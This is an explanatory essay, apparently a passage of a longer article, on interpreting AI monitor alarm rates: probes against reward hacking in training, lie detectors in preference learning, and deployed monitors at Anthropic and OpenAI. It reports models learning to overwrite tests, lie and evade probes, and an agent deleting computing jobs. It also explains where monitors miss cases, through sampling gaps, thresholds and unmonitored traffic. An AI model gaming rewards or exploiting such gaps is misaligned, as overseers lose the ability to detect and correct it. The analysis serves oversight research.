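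Lowering the threshold can also help, even if the FPR becomes very high. In the medical environment, the probe flagged 10% of honest responses and 18% of hacks at its original threshold, and it did not reduce hacking. At a lower threshold, it flagged 48% of honest responses and 75% of hacks. Combined with easier questions and screening instead of penalties, the lower threshold cut the hacking rate by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. Human reviewers couldn't work with an FPR of 48%, but in training, wrongly screening out an answer mostly wastes computation. Similar changes with the biography probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. When a stronger judge replaced that probe, hacking fell by 86 points.

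### Perfect screening that failed

Wong and colleagues also screened responses with the true labels, which removed every hack from the updates without removing any honest responses. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

The cause was the definition of a hack, which covered only responses that overwrote the tests, passed them and did not solve the problem. The screen therefore kept failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that overwrote them anyway. Those correct solutions were labeled acceptable and earned full reward, so the model learned from them to overwrite tests. A TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% did not prevent this, because the labels left out part of the behavior that training needed to discourage.

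In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an attempted shortcut as positive whether or not it succeeds. They trained a monitor on Qwen3-8B's activations as it wrote code, using about 133,000 labeled attempts, and used the monitor's score as a penalty in GRPO. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor stayed accurate as the model changed.

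This is a much better result than Wong and colleagues got in most of their runs, but the conditions were easier for the monitor. It was trained on data from the same model in the same kind of environment, and the prompts openly invited shortcuts, so there were plenty of examples of them. Wong and colleagues had similar success with a probe trained on data from three unmonitored coding runs. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty based on the probe, hacking never took over and they found no sign of evasion. On seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the model learned to evade it.

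### Sending flagged answers to a labeler

In preference learning, a labeler picks the better of two answers and the model learns from those choices. Cheap labelers may prefer a convincing lie to the truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a remedy called SOLiD, in which a probe flags suspected lies and an expert labels those answers instead.

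They simulated both labelers with fixed probabilities. In a choice between a lie and the truth, the lie is chosen about 73% of the time if the probe misses it and 12% if the probe flags it. If the probe flags 70% of lies, the lie is chosen in about 30% of comparisons, so the labels favor honesty by more than two to one.

When the true positive rate (TPR) fell below about 70% to 75%, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers during training, so training can reinforce lies that go unflagged. Models trained with DPO, which learns only from a fixed set of answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic TPRs.

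Cutting the false positive rate (FPR) from 1% to 0.1% could therefore make the model less honest, although the same change would usually be an improvement in a review queue. At an FPR of 1%, the probe caught about 91% of lies, and training produced mostly honest models. At 0.1%, it caught about 68%, and the outcome depended on KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With weak regularization, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, but lying fell toward zero when regularization was strong.

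Cundy and Gleave had only about 300 validation examples to set the threshold. Even thresholds that produced no false positives on those examples caught 50% to 60% of lies, and they estimate that choosing a stricter one would take thousands of examples. They also found that many lies from a deceptive model scored just below the training threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could still have caught these lies after training, but with more false positives.

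Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was weaker at lower TPRs.

The false positive rate depended heavily on where the detector's training data came from. At a TPR of 90%, a detector trained on the same dataset as the model flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Half of the answers in these experiments were lies. If only 1% were lies and the false positive rate were 43%, about 98% of the answers sent to the expert would be honest.

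A cheaper version of the method rejects flagged answers without asking an expert, so training treats honest answers flagged by mistake as bad examples. FAR.AI, the organization behind both studies, warns that this version works as well as the original only when the FPR is low. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues also report a test in which the FPR reached about 50% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and they found no loss of honesty even then. Every comparison in these experiments paired a lie with the truth, which may have made the training unusually tolerant of false positives.

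### Noticing when hacking starts

An alarm can also cover a whole training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors could find the step at which hacking began. In rubric-based training, a language model grades open-ended answers against a list of criteria. The researchers added a known bias to the grades, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and waited for Qwen3-4B to exploit it.

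They dated the onset to the first step where the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the biased behavior was common among high-scoring answers. Both conditions need a cutoff, so they tried 12 combinations of cutoffs and reported the most frequent result and the full range.

The paper's own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that can choose which steps to inspect and run statistics on the logs. A simpler monitor looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Neither had access to the hidden bonus.

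| Training task and bias | Onset (range) | RHDA's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, favored words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, favored words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | none |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | none |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | none |

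RHDA's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the format run, where the behavior spread gradually. The simple monitor missed three runs, possibly in part because its samples were small. If a fifth of answers show the behavior, three random answers will all lack it 51% of the time. The monitor also judged each step separately, and a friendly closing line looks suspicious only when compared with earlier answers.

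These results don't show how quickly either detector would raise an alarm during training, because both worked from complete logs. RHDA could use evidence from step 400 to date an onset at step 86. All six runs in the test contained hacking. Wang and colleagues left out two runs that never developed it, so there is no estimate of how often RHDA would report hacking in a clean run.

### What the training record can't show

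Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code often uses a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone can't reveal that a verifier accepts some wrong answers. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, starting model, prompts and training algorithm. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Training depends on whether the verifier accepts an answer, not on whether the answer is correct. The records in the two worlds therefore have the same probability distribution, and any rule that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, as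 in Atarmla's blind-set theorem for drifting scores.

Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell from the record which ones they are. No correction based only on the record can guarantee less hacking without losing correct answers, because the record would be the same if the hacks and the correct answers among the accepted answers were swapped. A correction that suppresses the hacks in one case would suppress the correct answers in the other.

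This is consistent with RHDA's success, because a language model that finds self-praise suspicious already has an idea of what a good answer looks like. If the developers had wanted self-praise, training could have produced the same logs and RHDA would have raised the same alarm. Probes trained on labeled examples also bring in outside information, but they can become less accurate as the model changes.

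Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They added a correction that pushed the model away from the wrong answers found in audits, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task was artificial and the audits were always right, so a real training run would probably gain less.

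Detecting hacking takes fewer audits than correcting it. If 5% of accepted answers are hacks, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same calculation gave the minimum of 59 benign calibration cases for a 5% limit on the FPR.

### The three rules during an outbreak

No one seems to have compared fixed-fraction, fixed-FPR and FDR rules in a training run, so this comparison is based on reasoning rather than experiment. Suppose each step has 256 responses and the monitor catches 80% of hacks at every threshold used. One rule flags the top 5% of scores, another fixes the FPR at 5%, and the third applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with an FDR limit of 10%. In the last row, the model has learned to evade the monitor, which now flags hacks no more often than honest answers.

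| Stage | Flag the top 5% | Fix the FPR at 5% | Limit the FDR to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: no hacks | 13 alarms, all false | about 13, all false | none in at least 9 of 10 steps |
| During: 51 hacks | 13, at best all real | about 51, 41 real | about 45, 41 real |
| After: 230 hacks, monitor still works | 13, at best all real | about 185, 184 real | about 186, 184 real |
| After: 230 hacks, monitor evaded | 13, about 12 real by chance | about 13, about 12 real | usually none |

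When alarms lead to penalties, the rules also create different incentives. Flagging the top 5% strongly deters hacking at first, because the first few hacks probably rank near the top. But the chance that any one hack raises an alarm falls to at most 25% when there are 51 hacks and 6% when there are 230, so the expected penalty per hack shrinks as the model hacks more.

The FDR rule has the opposite weakness, which is that it can miss hacks while they are rare. With 256 responses per step, a single hack can raise an alarm only if there are at least 2,559 honest calibration responses. The first hacks may therefore go unpunished while the model is learning that hacking earns reward. The knockoff filter would have the same problem, because at this FDR limit it raises either no alarms or at least ten. A fixed FPR gives each hack the same 80% chance of an alarm at every stage, as long as the monitor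 still detects hacks equally well.

A quota also gives the model a constant incentive to lower its scores. Under a fixed threshold, the penalties end once all answers score below it, as nearly happened in the run where alarms fell from 60% to almost none. If the operator resets the threshold at every step to flag the top 5%, some answers always get a penalty, and the model always gains by lowering its scores further. A threshold that adapts toward a target alarm rate would have much the same effect and would also absorb slow drift.

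The fixed-FPR and FDR rules need fresh calibration data as the model changes. Collecting it may take little work early in a run. Wong and colleagues suggest that an operator could set the threshold from the false positive rate in the first 15 to 20 steps, before hacking emerges. Once hacking is common, honest answers are scarce. If only 10% of answers are honest, finding 59 of them means labeling about 590 answers.

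Under a fixed FPR, the first and last rows of the table have the same number of alarms, although one model never hacks and the other hacks 90% of the time. Auditing two random answers from the model that hacks would expose at least one hack 99% of the time.

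## Deployed systems: what published alarm rates mean

Some AI companies publish how often their monitors raise alarms in real use. Most of these figures give the share of all traffic that triggers an alarm, whether real or false. The best-documented system is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It looks for misuse by users rather than misbehavior that starts with the model, but the arithmetic of alarm rates is the same for both.

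### From 0.1% of test conversations to 0.05% of real queries

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of this system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In their experiments, they set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They then kept each threshold fixed, so the share of other traffic that it flagged could vary.

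The final version ran as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of queries. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live queries without acting on the results.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its final system's 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, while the 0.38%, from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is an increase in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final system's rate is only about a third lower than that. The four versions also protected three different Claude models, and their traffic may have differed.

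### Why a first stage can flag far more

The final system has two stages. A probe on the model's activations scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's to decide whether to refuse. Of a million queries, about 55,000 reach the larger classifier and 500 end in a refusal, so the second stage clears more than 99% of what it receives.

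The first stage can flag this much because its false alarms only use some extra computation, whereas a false alarm at the second stage denies a user an answer. The two thresholds therefore serve different purposes. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from past tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold by the 0.1% rule.

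The second stage can't catch anything that the first stage misses. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A low threshold in the first stage limits this loss, and the final system still uses only 3.5% as much computation as the older design.

### What the 0.05% establishes

The figure is good evidence of the burden on users, which is one refusal in 2,000 queries. It also puts an upper bound on the false positive rate. Harmless queries make up nearly all traffic, so even if every flagged query was harmless, the rate was barely above 0.05%.

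That rate is an average. At that rate, a person who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if alarms were independent. People who ask about science probably have a higher chance, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The rate on harmless queries would be 0.04% if 100 of the 500 refusals in a million queries were for harmful requests, and zero if all 500 were. The figure also doesn't measure the system's precision or how much harm it misses.

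### Evidence from red-teaming

To test detection, Anthropic paid people to try to break the system, a practice called red-teaming. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers that scored at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards.

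| Version | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that sees both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, with one found in 198,000 queries over about 1,700 hours of attempts. At the older design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if vulnerabilities occurred independently. The count alone doesn't firmly establish that the final system is better than the older one, and it can't distinguish the final system from the two versions in between.

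No participant found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system. No participant found one against the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the bounty program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

None of these results is a true positive rate. The closest figure is an attack success rate of about 1.4% against the best probe, measured on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The attacks in that set were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the probe might do better.

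### From an alarm rate to a prevalence

With outside estimates of the TPR and FPR, an operator can calculate the prevalence from the formula given earlier:

prevalence = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the alarm rate is 0.05% and we assume a TPR of 80%, the answer depends almost entirely on the FPR.

| FPR | Implied prevalence | Harmful queries in 10 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0625% | 6,250 | 100% |
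| 0.02% | 0.0375% | about 3,750 | 60% |
| 0.04% | 0.0125% | about 1,250 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Changing the FPR by 0.01 percentage points can change the estimate from 1,250 harmful queries to none, so an FPR from other data won't be accurate enough. If the operator assumed all of WildChat was harmless and used 0.1% as the FPR, the formula would give a negative prevalence.

Measuring such a low FPR directly requires a lot of human review. To estimate an FPR of 0.04% to within 0.005 percentage points with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 600,000 production queries that people had confirmed to be harmless.

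Reading the alarms is much cheaper. The harmful queries that the monitor catches are a share of traffic equal to the alarm rate times the precision, so

prevalence = alarm rate × precision / TPR.

If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen alarms and find that 40 are real, the precision is 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. With a TPR of 80%, the prevalence is between about 0.009% and 0.016%. These 200 readings can replace the 600,000 because the operator needs the FPR only to estimate how many alarms are false, and reviewers can estimate that directly from the sample.

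### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

The TPR is harder to estimate because it depends on cases that raised no alarm. An operator can have people read a random sample of unflagged items, but finding no misbehavior in that sample is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged queries and find nothing harmful. If 0.1% of unflagged queries were harmful, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 million unflagged queries would include 10,000 missed cases.

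At an alarm rate of 0.05%, those 10 million queries produce 5,000 alarms, of which 1,000 are real if the precision is 20%. If the monitor missed up to 10,000 harmful queries, the TPR could be as low as 9%. To support a TPR of 80%, the operator would have to show that the monitor missed at most 250, which requires a sample of about 120,000 unflagged queries with no harmful ones among them.

With a two-stage system, reviewers can use their time better by sampling the queries that reach the second stage and pass it. Out of 10 million queries, about 545,000 would do so. If reviewers check 3,000 of these and find nothing harmful, that puts an upper bound of about 545 on the missed cases in the group. The other 94.5% of traffic still needs its own sample, because it would contain any harmful query that fooled the first-stage probe.

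In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a check of this kind on the systems that monitored and scored the model in training and testing. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, choosing a substantial minority of them by methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, such as random sampling. They saw few important misses. A reader would need the number of randomly chosen transcripts to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate.

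### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's monitor looks for misbehavior by the model itself. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher who works on the system, the monitor covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. When the post was written, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). The more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

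According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work, over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alarms, and no real conversation reached the highest level, meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If there were at least 20 million trajectories, 1,000 alarms would be at most 0.005% of them. This is only a rough alarm rate, because the alarms are counted in conversations and the total in trajectories. It also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave on their own, since many of the alarms came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. These tests are more useful for estimating the TPR, because the operator knows how many bad cases it planted and can count how many the monitor flagged.

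An operator who sees no top-level alarms can bound only the product of prevalence and TPR. With no alarms in 10 million trajectories, the operator can be 95% confident that this product is below about 3 in 10 million. That allows for at most about three cases of scheming if the monitor catches every case, but up to about 300 if it catches 1% of them.

OpenAI does offer one piece of evidence on missed cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees reported ten interactions, flagging all ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor catches at least 74% of such cases. The evidence also covers only cases that people noticed without the monitor's help. A commenter on the researcher's post called employee reports a low bar and asked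 how OpenAI tests the monitor against attempts to evade it. The researcher replied that such testing was a high priority.

### Comparing two models with the same monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more exact figures. Before release, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal coding traffic and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of each, using simulated tools. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

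| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| 4 | none | none |

The same monitor on the same set of tasks has an alarm rate of 13.62% or 0.063% for Astra, depending on which severity level counts as an alarm. Level 3 covers actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI states that every level 4 alarm so far has been a false positive or a response to a synthetic test, so precision at that level has been zero outside tests.

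Comparing two models on the same tasks removes part of the base-rate problem. If the monitor has the same TPR and FPR for both models, then

difference in alarm rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in prevalence.

The false alarms largely cancel between the two models, so a lower alarm rate means less misbehavior. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would be very rare if both models were equally likely to set off an alarm.

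But the monitor's TPR may differ between the two models. The monitor judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Suppose there were no false alarms and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's. The prevalence would then be almost the same, 0.169% for Sol and 0.158% for Astra. These TPRs are invented, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra misbehaves less, but we can't tell from the alarm rates alone how much of the drop is real.

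The system card does report recall, another name for the TPR, for specific kinds of misbehavior. When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave, its monitors' recall ranged from 100% for attacks on a planted target to near zero for deliberate underperformance on a multiple-choice test. No single TPR could represent both kinds of misbehavior in the prevalence formula.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines how oversight could degrade. UK AISI also tested Astra and found that it could reason more without writing anything down and had more control over what it did write. Both abilities could help it evade monitoring, so a TPR measured on older models may overstate the TPR on newer ones.

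### Detection rates beside an alarm rate

Anthropic's April 2026 update is unusual because it reports a monitor's alarm rate on real internal traffic alongside its detection rates on test cases. One of Anthropic's monitors reads both the prompts and the outputs of Claude agents. Anthropic first ran this monitor without a chain of thought and later let it reason before giving a verdict.

| Material | No reasoning | With reasoning |
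|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, where agents attempt hidden side tasks | 89% | 94% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| Real internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The more than threefold rise in the last row doesn't show that misbehavior increased, because the monitor had changed and the traffic may have too. The document marks the alarm rate on real traffic "lower is better", which treats these alarms as mostly false. That is reasonable if misbehavior is much rarer than 1%, but we can't confirm this from the table. With a TPR of 90%, a 1% alarm rate is compatible with any prevalence from zero to 1.1%.

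The detection rates also range widely. The best strategy found by a red-teamer from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, got past both versions nearly every time. Anthropic expects that its models wouldn't discover or reliably use such weaknesses on their own.

Few of these alarms reach a person, because a second stage removes 95% of them and a summarizing tool then picks out a few dozen transcripts a week for researchers. This last step works much like a quota, so the number of transcripts reviewed is a poor guide to how many deserve review. When Anthropic planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four. With so few cases, the true share it would surface could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage surfaced neither.

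### Traffic that no monitor checks

A detection rate applies only to items the monitor checks. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's internal traffic, the monitor for prompts and outputs sampled 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other programmatic traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

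If a monitor checks 0.2% of calls and catches 90% of the bad ones it checks, it catches 0.18% of all bad calls. Sampling lowers detection less when misbehavior continues over many steps. If an agent makes ten bad calls and the monitor has a 25% chance of sampling each one, it has a 94% chance of checking at least one. Other monitors cover some of the same traffic. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

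Gaps can also arise by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and the recording of alarms for about 50,000 contractors. An alarm rate for customer traffic would not have revealed this gap. At an alarm rate of 0.05%, the contractors' 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 alarms, though the real number could have been very different because contractors don't use a model as customers do.

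OpenAI has gone furthest towards full monitoring coverage. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announces misalignment monitoring for all external use of Astra with tools, in addition to the company's internal monitoring.

### What a published alarm rate should state

For an outsider to interpret an alarm rate, the operator should publish these facts with it:

- The number of alarms and the number of items checked, in the same unit, with the dates. Two counts allow a reader to calculate the margin of error, which a bare percentage doesn't.
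- The share of traffic that the monitor checked, how the operator chose it, and which users or products it left out.
- The stage and severity at which an item counts as an alarm, and what happens next, such as a refusal or a human review.
- How the operator set the threshold, on what data, and whether it has moved since. If it moves to keep the alarm rate on target, the rate says almost nothing about the model.
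- How many alarms people reviewed, how they chose them, and how many were real. Planted test cases need a separate count.
- The TPR for each kind of misbehavior, with the number of test cases, the model that produced them, and whether anyone tried to evade the monitor.
- The number of randomly chosen unflagged items that people read, and how many were bad.
- Any change to the monitor, the model or the traffic since the last published figure.

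Some of these details could help an attacker, and Anthropic withheld parts of its account for that reason. An operator can still publish the counts from its reviews and audits while keeping the threshold and known weaknesses private.
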